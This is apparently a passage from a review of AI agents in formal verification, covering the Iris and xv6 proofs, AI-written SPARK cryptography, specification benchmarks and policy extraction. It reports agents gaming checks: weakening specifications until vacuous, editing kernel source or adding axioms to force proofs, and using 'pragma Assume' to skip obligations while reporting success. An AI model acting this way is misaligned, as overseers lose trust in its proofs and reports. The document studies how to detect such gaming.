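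A newer general-purpose model did much better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that gives Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, a whole lemma to prove by any approach. Rocq checks the proof. If it fails, the agent receives the error and the unfinished goal, and can try again up to 30 times. Aria also stops any proof step that runs for more than five minutes, and rejects edits that skip a proof, assume the result or alter the lemma.

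Kan and colleagues tested Aria on Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once in shared memory. An expert can spend hours or days proving a single Iris lemma. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, 79% of them at the first attempt. The most retries any lemma needed was 28. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma.

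Iris's original proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. During the test it had no access to the internet or to the project's history, and Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is trivial. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas in three files that nobody had translated from Rocq to Lean. These lemmas had no Lean proofs that the model could have seen in training, although Rocq proofs existed.

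A more important limitation is that people had already planned the theory. Kan and colleagues removed only the proofs and left every definition and lemma statement, the product of more than a decade of work on Iris. A good series of lemmas contains much of the argument, because each proof can build on earlier results. Smaller lemmas also seem easier to prove. Aria proved 76% of the 49 lemmas in Rocq at the first attempt, and 90% in Lean, where the same material is divided into 72 lemmas, though the change of proof assistant may explain part of the difference.

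### A kernel that nobody had designed for proof

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) started with a program that had no such theory. xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that Kaashoek helped write for teaching at MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, fewer than seL4 had in 2009, but it does several things that seL4's developers avoided so that their proof would be feasible. It runs on several processor cores at once, accepts interrupts while kernel code is running, and contains a file system that has to survive power failures.

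The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, which contains 8,725 instructions. The instructions run on a mathematical model of a computer that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The processor part of the model comes from the organisation that maintains the standard. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, the disk, other devices and the possibility of a power failure at any moment.

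Because the proof is about the machine code, it doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. At one point the C code divides a distance in memory by 360. GCC compiles this to a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by 5,738,987,045,154,082,725, which in 64-bit arithmetic divides a multiple of 45 by 45. The proof has to show that this gives the right answer, so it would have failed if GCC had chosen the wrong constant.

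The main theorem describes what a user can see on the console. It starts with the computer switched off, the kernel's bytes ready to load and the original files on the disk. In every possible execution, whatever the order in which the cores and devices act and whenever the power fails, the console shows only output that the specification allows. If the user types

`echo hello world`

the system may print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that the program could not start, but nothing else. If the user saves a word in a file and restarts the machine, a command that reads the file must not print a different word. The theorem therefore depends on the shell and six other small programs as well as the kernel, and the proof covers all of them.

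The specification covers only certain commands. If the user overwrites the shell program, for example, the theorem no longer restricts the output, though it still guarantees that nothing can corrupt the kernel.

The theorem also omits two important properties. It doesn't guarantee progress, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out information leaks, so one program might be able to learn another's data. seL4's confidentiality proof rules out such leaks except through timing. Finally, the proof assumes that each core's writes become visible in order, which the RISC-V standard doesn't require of every processor.

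### Proving one function at a time

To see what can go wrong on several cores, suppose a shared counter holds 5 and two cores each try to add 1. Each core loads the number, adds 1 and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores anything, both store 6 and one addition disappears.

A kernel prevents this with a lock, a variable that is 1 while some core holds the lock and 0 otherwise. To prove that the lock works, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used *separation logic*, on which Iris is based. In this logic, the statement

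count ↦ v

means that the counter holds v, and it also acts as a permission to use the counter. Nobody can copy the permission, and a core may read or change the counter only while it has it. The lock's invariant is

(lock = 0 and the lock keeps the permission) or (lock = 1 and the lock does not keep it).

The proof then follows a core through these steps:

1. The core writes 1 to the lock and reads the old value in a single instruction. If the old value was 1, it tries again.
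2. If the old value was 0, the invariant implies that the lock had the permission, so the core can take it.
3. The core adds 1 to the counter. No other core can have the permission, so the proof can treat this one as if it were alone.
4. The core returns the permission and sets the lock to 0, which makes the invariant true again.

The proof of each function refers only to the permissions that the function needs, so it doesn't have to cover the rest of the kernel. The seL4 team, by contrast, had to check many invariants across the whole kernel.

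A final proof combines the functions and shows that all the invariants can hold together when the machine starts. This proof exposed a bug in how xv6 prints text. The kernel's messages and the output of ordinary programs reached the serial port by different routes, and an agent had proved each route correct by assuming that the route controlled the port. The combined proof failed because both routes needed the same permission. In the real kernel, both routes could write at the same moment and overfill the port's buffer.

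### A bug in the hardware model

The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a search program, one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean. One of the kernel bugs could make a new program run instructions left over from an old one, because xv6 didn't clear a cache after loading new code.

The bug in the RISC-V model involved page tables, which the kernel uses to control which memory each program can reach. The processor marks a page-table entry when a program uses it. In the model, the following could happen:

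1. Core A reads an entry in order to mark it.
2. Core B deletes the entry, so that the kernel can reuse the memory.
3. Core A writes the marked entry back, which restores the access that core B had just removed.

The model's developers agreed that this was an error. The corrected model checks the entry and marks it in one uninterrupted step.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this bug because it let the modelled processor break the kernel's invariants, so the proof could not succeed. If a model leaves out bad behaviour that the real hardware allows, the proof succeeds despite the error. To look for such errors, they ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a RISC-V circuit board and a simulated processor, and checked whether their model allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. In one, their model disk always handled requests in the order they arrived, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered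 them. They corrected the model and updated the proof. The tests make the model more credible, but they can't show that it covers everything the hardware might do.

### What the people still did

Agents running in Claude Code wrote almost all of the xv6 proof in 102 days, for less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus the cost of rented computers. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, the total would be 204 person-days, or about 0.56 person-years. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is loose because the two proofs establish different properties and the xv6 project could build on Iris and an existing processor model. But those advantages alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

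The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Most asked for something simple, such as a proof of a particular function. The longer prompts usually concerned design, where the agents were weak. For the file system, the agents initially specified what every function did to individual blocks on the disk, and the specifications became too long and fragile for them to finish the proofs. The agents could complete the proofs after the researchers made them define files and directories and write the specifications in those terms.

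Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. The researchers then threw the work away and started again with more precise instructions. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that in each of these cases they had not fully understood the problem when they assigned it.

When a proof was difficult, the agents also sometimes weakened the specification, in some cases until it was vacuous. At first, each function's specification was in the same file as its proof. The researchers responded by giving each function four files: one for the specification, one for the machine instructions, one for the proof, and one that connects the proof to those of the functions that this function calls. This made it clear which files an agent should leave alone while working on a proof.

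In another case, an agent could not prove that xv6 safely allocates a new file record, because a bug elsewhere in the kernel made the claim false. The agent didn't notice the bug and, on one attempt, changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work. On another, it added the missing claim as an axiom. The researchers caught the first change because the agent couldn't alter the official source code, and the second because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem.

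A more serious mistake lasted until the kernel proof was almost finished. The theorem about surviving power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't cover files a user had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked whether every part of the project was complete.

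People can find mistakes of this kind without reading the 1.6 million lines of proof. The statement of the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 0.3% of the total, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model. As in other large proofs, a weak internal specification normally makes the main proof fail. But the theorem about power failures was a final result, so people had to read its assumptions.

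### Repairing the proof

Because the proof refers to exact bytes, even a small change to the source code can move addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and have timings for 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, after an added check moved most of the kernel's addresses. All 25 together used less than 2% of the project's agent time.

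Most of these updates were mechanical, so they don't show that agents could repair proofs as easily after a change to a kernel's basic design. The slowest work on xv6 was changing specifications and invariants that many proofs shared. For example, the researchers replaced their first model of memory with a more realistic one, in which a core may briefly read an old value. An agent then spent about two days revising its plan for the proofs about the disk cache. Two other agents reviewed the plan, and the three exchanged about ten revisions in a few hours. The original agent finished the proofs in about two hours.

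Agents later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, with far less supervision than the original needed. The Lean version is about half as long and checks about five times as fast.

### What 100 million lines would take

The Rocq development has 1,597,440 lines, so there are about 240 lines of proof for each line of kernel source code. Segerie and Gédéon's hypothetical program of 100 million lines is about 15,000 times as large as xv6. In proportion, its proof would have 240 × 100 million = 24 billion lines. The other costs of the xv6 project can be scaled up in the same way:

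| | xv6 | 100 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 1.6 million | 24 billion |
| Running time of agents | 2,153 hours | 3,700 years |
| Subscriptions | Under $3,000 | About $45 million |
| Checking time on one 24-core machine | 81 minutes | 2.3 years |
| Researchers' time, at most | 0.56 person-years | 8,400 person-years |

These figures are only illustrative, and they are too high for several reasons. Proofs about machine code cover every instruction, so a proof about source code, combined with a verified compiler, would probably be much shorter. About 265,000 of the lines of proof concern the logic and the hardware in general, and proofs about other programs could reuse them. Another 264,000 concern the shell and other user programs, whose source code is not part of the 6,657 lines. Counting only the 724,667 lines written about the kernel gives 109 lines of proof per line of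 code, or 11 billion lines of proof for the larger program.

Interactions between parts of the program would raise the figures. If effort grows with the square of a program's size, as the data from seL4 suggested, the work would be another 15,000 times greater. Separation logic is meant to avoid this by keeping proofs independent of one another, but xv6 is too small to show whether that would work for a program of 100 million lines.

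A large AI developer could afford the computing costs in the table. The checking could finish much sooner than 2.3 years, because many machines can check separate functions at once. The 8,400 person-years are harder to supply, and that figure may be an underestimate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich knew xv6 well, and its main concepts, such as files and processes, have been familiar to programmers for decades. If an AI had designed the program, someone would first have to find the right concepts for describing its parts, which is the work the agents did worst. More capable agents may need less help with this, but people would still have to decide whether the final theorem is the one they want.

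## Do AI authors prove the right thing?

When researchers verified xv6, they caught AI agents weakening its specifications. A designer of successors might also let the AI write the specification, so that the same agent writes the code, the description of what the code should do, and the proof that the two match. The proof checker would then confirm only that the code matches the agent's own description of the task.

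### 77,700 lines of security software

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) tried this at the German company secunet. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal verification. It includes encryption algorithms, some meant to withstand quantum computers, and the protocols behind secure web connections, private networks and remote login. The software has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, the separate conditions that must hold for the code to meet its specifications. The agents proved every obligation, nearly all with the automatic tool GNATprove and a few in Isabelle. A human supervisor suggested strategies and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. The only part that people had written and specified was a hash map of 1,800 lines.

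Philipp estimates from a single comparison that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying by hand. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify a comparable version of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, or 40 times less. Philipp halves that factor to 20 to allow for review and for building up the agents' instructions, and calls the comparison only illustrative.

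Most of the proofs also establish fairly little. For the post-quantum algorithms and the protocols, they mainly show that the code never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it. Only some simpler algorithms, such as the AES cipher, have been proved to compute the right function. None of the proofs show that the protocols are secure.

### Two faults that passed every proof

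FrodoKEM packs the bits of a short message into a grid of 64 numbers. Its smallest version uses a 128-bit message, so each number holds two bits. The larger versions use 192-bit and 256-bit messages, so each number has to hold three or four bits, but the agent's encoder always used two.

Packing too few bits causes no overflow or invalid memory access, so every proof obligation was true. The encoder also passed the official tests for the smallest version. Philipp found the fault only by running the official tests for the larger ones.

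The other fault was in SSH, the protocol for remote login. When two computers open a connection, they agree on a secret K and compute a hash H of the details of their exchange. They then derive several keys, with a different letter X for each. The standard requires

key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The agent wrote

key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

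Swapping two fields gives a different hash, so the keys were wrong. Every obligation still held, because the specification did not mention the order of the fields. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake worked because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The connection then failed at the first encrypted packet.

Two copies of the agent's program could have exchanged packets without error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys. A proof that both ends always derive the same key would also have succeeded.

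### How the agent avoided difficult proofs

SPARK has a command, `pragma Assume`, that makes GNATprove accept a condition without proof. An agent working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum method, could not prove some obligations, so it used this command to bypass them and reported success. Philipp discovered this in a human review and added a rule against it to the agents' instructions. The agent later switched off verification for many parts of the code with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Philipp could not ban this setting because some code, such as network connection handling, needs it. He still relies on human review to find misuse.

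If people have already written the specification, software can prevent some of this. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training setup in which the agent receives a specification and must return it unchanged. A program compares the two versions and rejects any submission that adds, drops or weakens a clause.

An agent can still exploit what a fixed specification leaves out. *Vero* (2026) compares agents verifying a given program with agents that could write their own for the same specifications. In five cases where an agent chose a different algorithm, it proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the given programs. For one task, agents submitted a program that tries every ordering and picks the best. With 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so such a program can be correct but far too slow to use.

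### How often models write the wrong specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, measured how well models turn a description in English into a formal specification. They used 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. For each problem, the model had to write one condition that defines the valid inputs and another that defines the correct outputs, in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The researchers made these conditions executable and ran them on four groups of examples:

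- valid inputs, which the specification should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which it should accept
- incorrect outputs, which it should reject

Many of the examples came from contestants who had been trying to break each other's programs.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. The three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, largely because many of their specifications did not compile.

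GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 245 problems. In 54 cases, its specification did not compile. The reported pass rates imply that about 110 other specifications were too weak, because they accepted everything they should have but also something wrong. The remaining 80 or so failed on a valid input or a correct output, mostly because they were too strict, and some were also too weak.

One problem is to pair up all the whole numbers in a range so that no pair has a common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification requires only that the numbers in a pair are not both even. For the range 3 to 6, it accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

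The model could often solve the problems it specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues could test this on 187 of them, and the model wrote a correct ordinary Python program for 153. Writing a program can be easier because the program has to find only one correct answer. For the pairing problem, it can pair each number with its neighbour, since neighbouring numbers never share a divisor greater than 1, but the specification has to separate all correct pairings from all incorrect ones.

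Asking a model to review the specifications catches only some of the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed the 191 specifications it had written that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49.

### Specifications for real software

Contest problems are specified fairly precisely, but issue reports for real software often aren't. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. They tested how often Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the issues, meaning its code change passed hidden tests. Where the table gives a range, it covers three verification tools.

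| What Opus 4.8 received or had to do | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Only the issue and the existing code | 85.0% |
| Also had to write a specification and verify its code against it | 83.8–85.6% |
| Also received a list of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| Also received a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Verification did not measurably help when the model wrote its own specification. A correct specification helped a lot, and only part of the gain came from revealing which code to change. The hidden tests were also incomplete. When auditors searched for inputs where the model's change behaved differently from the developers' fix, the first figure in the table fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

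Ma and colleagues also had the model write specifications without fixing the code, and used a panel of language models to judge them. The judges ran candidate programs through the verifier and compared the assumptions with the real code. On average, 56% of the specifications passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of what the issue required.

One issue concerned a date-entry form in Django, a tool for building websites. Python reports one kind of error for an impossible date, such as 31 February, and another for a year too large to store. Django handled only the first error, so an enormous year could crash the form. The developers' fix still returns the numbers the user entered for an impossible date, but returns "0-0-0" for an enormous year. Opus 4.8 wrote a specification with only two outcomes, "valid" and "fallback". It doesn't specify the returned text,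 so a program that returns the wrong text for an enormous year satisfies it.

This audit may be too harsh on the model, because the judges saw the developers' fix and the names of the hidden tests, while the model saw neither. Some issues contain too little information for a correct specification. In one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the person who reported the problem suggested capping a threshold at 1, but the developers set it to infinity. Ma and colleagues found that for 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the verification tool, a correct specification had to include information missing from the issue.

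### Testing a specification with wrong programs

A good specification should rule out wrong programs, so one can test it by writing some. Ma and colleagues did this for the specifications in their benchmark:

1. They verified the corrected program, which had to pass.
2. They tried to verify the original program with the bug, which had to fail.
3. They changed the corrected program one operator at a time, for instance from + to −. Nearly all of these altered programs, called *mutants*, had to fail.
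4. They had language models write wrong programs designed to pass. If one did, the specification needed another condition.

Deliberately wrong programs can expose gaps that small mutations miss. Another Django issue required the software to clear an object's ID from memory after deleting its record, and the fix was a single line. A specification that required only this would accept a program that cleared the ID but reported the wrong number of deleted records. One version of the corrected program had no operators to change, so the researchers could not use mutation testing. They had to rely on the original bug and on deliberately wrong programs, and 19 such attacks revealed no weakness.

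Mutation can also give false alarms. In a program that finds the largest number in a list, changing > to ≥ makes no difference to the answer. A mutant that passes verification therefore shows a weakness only if it gives a different output for some valid input.

DafnyCert, Silva and colleagues' tool for the verification language Dafny, searches for both the mutant and the input. One function in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its specification required only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. Anyone can confirm that the specification is weak by verifying both programs and running them on this input. The same kind of replacement would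 expose the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies.

DafnyCert can also prove that a specification is *strong*, meaning that it allows exactly one output for every valid input. Suppose P(x) means that x is a valid input, and Q(x, y) means that the specification accepts y as the output for x. Dafny has to prove that

if P(x), Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′.

This rules out a second output, and verifying the original program shows that there is at least one.

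Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of all 3,910 functions in two existing collections as strong or weak. Their tool produced 91.3% of the certificates automatically. An AI agent wrote nearly all of the rest, and the same validator checked them. Only 587 specifications were strong. In one collection, a language model had been asked to write strong specifications, but of the 359 single-function files labelled strong, 252 had weak ones. People had labelled the other collection by hand, and 19 of the 185 specifications they considered strong were weak.

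A specification should sometimes allow several outputs. The pairing problem has many correct answers, and a specification that allowed only one would wrongly reject the others. A strong specification can also require the wrong output. For example, a specification that defined exactly how FrodoKEM's encoder packs two bits into each number would be strong, and mutation testing would reveal no fault in it.

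### Checking for contradictory assumptions

If a specification assumes that an input is both less than 5 and greater than 10, no input is valid. Every claim about the output for valid inputs is then true, and a verifier can accept any program. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) checks for such contradictions after each successful verification of a Rust program.

Real contradictions can be hard to notice. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) used AI agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals assumed that a list of zeros was complete and in a certain order, but the list could not be both. A language model translated the statement back into English, and a second model still judged it faithful to the original. A later review of the proof revealed the contradiction.

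Mei and Douglas now replace the conclusion of each theorem with an arbitrary statement that Lean has no facts about, and run the same proof again. If it still works, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. Silva and colleagues add the claim "false" at the end of a Dafny proof. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions are contradictory, but a failure to prove it doesn't show that they are consistent, because Dafny may have missed the contradiction. Finding one input that satisfies all the assumptions does show that they are consistent, but not that they are the right ones.

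### Where the independent information comes from

Both faults that Philipp found came from misreading a standard. He caught them using official test results and OpenSSH, neither of which the agent had produced. Tests written by the agent are less useful, because it may make the same mistake in the tests as in the code. Wang and colleagues try to avoid a similar problem by basing specifications on a function's documentation instead of its code, so that a bug in the code does not end up in the specification.

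*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to compare a specification with tests from another source. One agent writes an executable specification from the task description without seeing the tests. The system formalises the tests separately, and Lean checks whether the two agree. If they don't, Lean can prove that any program matching the specification must fail a test. A person still has to decide whether the specification or the test is wrong. If both omit the same requirement, the check won't detect the omission.

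Mei and Douglas check a mathematical formula by calculating both sides with an independent numerical library and comparing the results. They combined this with their check for contradictions and with language-model judges, and tested the combination on three sets of statements. Of the statements it accepted, 4.8%, 1.9% and 9.2% were wrong, compared with 15.7%, 4.4% and 14.8% for GPT-5.5 alone. The combination also flagged 45%, 38% and 15% of the correct statements, so people had more to review. The numerical comparison can also miss an error that occurs at only one point if it doesn't test that point.

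Philipp suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing their programs. The comparison could reveal a mistake that only one agent made, such as the swapped fields in SSH. It works less well if the agents misread the standard in the same way. Opus 4.8 misunderstood the Django date issue the same way in two separate runs, treating both errors alike. Agents based on different models may share fewer mistakes, but Philipp did not test this.

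He also proposes that standards organisations publish formal specifications that verification tools can read. With such a specification for SSH, the swapped fields would have made a proof fail. Standards organisations could write one because people had already agreed on how SSH should work, down to the order of the fields. A successor with new abilities may have no agreed standard, official test results or independent implementation to compare it with.

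## Can a trained network be turned into a program?

If a trained network already does the job, a designer can extract a program from it, compare the program with the network, and verify the program. Researchers have mostly tried this on small networks that play games, balance poles or do arithmetic.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

In these tasks, a *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. A policy can be a network or a *decision tree*, a program that makes a series of comparisons, such as "is the ball more than 3 units to the left?", until it reaches a leaf that names an action. Trees are hard to train directly because a small change to one comparison can change the actions in many situations at once. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and fitted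 a tree to its choices. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Let the current policy play, and record every state it reaches. The network plays in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds.
2. For each state, look up the action the network would choose, and add this example to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from all the examples, favouring states where a mistake is costly.
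4. Fit a new tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The tree has to play in step 1 because it makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to unfamiliar states. If all the examples came from the network's own games, none would show how to recover from those mistakes.

For step 3, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the network chooses every later action. Let V(s) be the total if the network chooses the first action too. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

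V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a),

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. In the video game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, this cost is close to zero while the ball is moving away and large just before it arrives. A small tree can then spend its few comparisons on the moments that matter. To play Atari's version of Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (comparisons and leaves), while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

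### What Bastani and colleagues proved

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" could not prove that its tree for Atari Pong never loses, because it had no mathematical description of how the game responds to each move. It therefore used a simplified version in which a single paddle keeps a ball bouncing off three walls. For this version, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored perfectly in test games.

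The specification was that the paddle never misses the ball. Bastani and colleagues assumed that the ball always moves at least 1 unit up or down per time step on a screen 20 units high. This let them use the invariant that a ball starting in the top half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the game both follow linear formulas within each region of the screen, so the researchers could write 40 steps of play as linear inequalities. They then had a solver search for a game in which the ball does not return.

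The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one comparison at the top, which selects a safer move in that situation. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked. With either change, the solver proved that the paddle never misses. Every check took less than five seconds.

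They proved three other kinds of property:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | The chosen move stays the same under small changes to each of five game states | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole on it | 3 are enough for a perfect score | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Balancing the pole in one place | 3 | From any nearby state, the cart and pole settle into the balanced position | 3.9 seconds |

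For the last tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a controller from classical control theory rather than a network. The network that balanced the pole had learned only to stop it falling, so neither the network nor its tree was stable in this sense. Both pole proofs also approximate the physics.

For comparison, they used Reluplex to check the first property for a network trained on Pong. Of the five states tested, four took between 12 and 649 seconds each, and the fifth timed out after an hour. Tools for verifying networks have improved a lot since then, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

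### What the proof says about the network

The original network did not make the mistake that lost the tree a game of simplified Pong, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether it made others. The proof about the repaired tree doesn't answer this question, because the two policies were different functions, even though both had perfect scores in 50 test games.

There are two ways to make the proof useful. One is to prove that the network and the program agree. If N(x) is the network's output and P(x) the program's, it is enough to show that

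|N(x) − P(x)| ≤ δ for every allowed input x.

Suppose the output must never exceed 10, the program's output P(x) never exceeds 9, and the network's output N(x) is always within δ = 0.5 of P(x). Then N(x) never exceeds 9.5, so the network is safe too. But proving that this bound holds for every allowed input requires the network verification tools that people hoped to avoid.

The other way is to run the program and discard the network. Nobody then needs to trust the network, just as nobody needs to trust the unknown supplier in proof-carrying code. This suits the proposal for successors better, but the program has to do the job about as well as the network did. It can also inherit the network's faults, since extraction aims to copy whatever the network does. Verification will expose an inherited fault only if it violates the specification.

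### How much the trees lose

For some tasks, turning a network into a program loses little performance. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, while the network it copied scored 4,189. Few people could follow a program that large, but a tree can be too large to read and still be quick for a solver to verify. Readability matters when somebody has to repair the tree or judge behaviour that no specification covers.

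Imitation works less well when the tree has to be small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) limited trees to seven comparisons and tested two methods on 13 small problems. VIPER copied a perfect policy, while the other method searched directly for the best tree of that size. Given two hours, the direct search did at least as well as VIPER on 11 of the problems. In one, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the direct search's tree scored 0.68. VIPER had used some of its comparisons to copy the perfect policy in a part of the ice that an agent following VIPER's tree never reached.

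An exact copy can also be needlessly complicated. For a problem about moving through a three-dimensional grid, an exact copy of the best policy needed 68 comparisons, but a tree with seven performed equally well. But the direct search needs a complete description of the problem, and it did much worse than VIPER at tic-tac-toe, the largest problem, with 2,424 states.

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, published a year later, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained trees by trial and error without such a description. They compared these trees and VIPER's, each limited to 16 leaves, with two kinds of network on 17 tasks. One of the tree methods beat both networks on four tasks. At tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, though, the trees' average scores were 0.67 and 0.86, while both networks scored at least 0.97. VIPER also failed whenever the network it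 copied did. In the three-dimensional grid, neither that network nor VIPER's tree ever reached the goal, although the directly trained tree often did. Vos and Verwer concede that even one of their own trees, with 29 nodes, may be too large to interpret completely.

The kind of comparison a decision tree can make can matter more than the number it makes. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) let trees test the difference between two quantities, such as the paddle's position minus the ball's, against a threshold. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees that could test only one quantity at a time did much worse, even with many nodes. Kohler and colleagues also found that VIPER's extra weight on states where a wrong action can lose the most reward made no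 difference on Atari Pong, possibly because their trees could compare two quantities. Their trees failed to control two simulated walking robots.

None of these trees has to recognise objects in images. Bastani and colleagues trained their Pong tree to imitate a network that played from images, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Kohler and colleagues read the positions of objects from the game's memory. A robot with a camera would need another component, probably a network, to supply these numbers, and the proof about the tree would assume that they were right.

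### Reading the algorithm inside a small network

VIPER looks only at what a network does. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted programs from the network's internal workings. They used *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that serves as memory. At each step the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next item, and then computes an output from the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, has four stages:

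1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that makes no errors in testing.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Collect the hidden states that occur and work out which whole numbers or bits they represent.
4. Find short formulas for how these numbers change, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, and these turned out to be the output digit and the digit carried to the next column. If x and y are the next digits of the two inputs, the extracted program computes

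output = 1 if carry + x + y is odd, otherwise 0,

new carry = 1 if carry + x + y is greater than 1, otherwise 0.

This is the method taught in school, starting from the right-hand column. It is also easy to verify. The two formulas guarantee that

output + 2 · (new carry) = carry + x + y,

so no column gains or loses anything, and a proof can extend this to numbers of any length by induction. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones it had never been tested on. They wrote this proof by hand.

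The proof again concerns the program, but here the network would also be easy to check. The program handles ten-digit binary numbers, which form 2^20, or about a million, possible pairs. The test used only 65,536 examples, but a computer could run the network on every pair. Verifying the network for numbers of any length would also require a proof that the hidden state never leaves its clusters.

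The second stage shows how little it can mean that code is in Python. Without it, the program for adding up the last five numbers in a list started with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and contained lines like

`next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`.

With it, the program simply stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed any task that the networks could not learn, so every failure was in the extraction. MIPS succeeded on binary addition but failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of hidden states, and no short formula fitted the table. In other cases, such as reporting which number has appeared most often, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, but MIPS looks only for bits and whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs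 and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not.

Transformers have a more complicated structure than these recurrent networks. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues took small transformers that had been trained to follow known programs, and trained another network to predict which of a transformer's connections carry out its program. On 16 transformers left out of its training, the network's median score was 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This method locates the relevant connections, but someone still has to work out what they compute. Tan and colleagues could score the predictions only because they knew the original programs, and they know of no established way to obtain a provably correct answer for an ordinary transformer.

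### Explaining a large network completely

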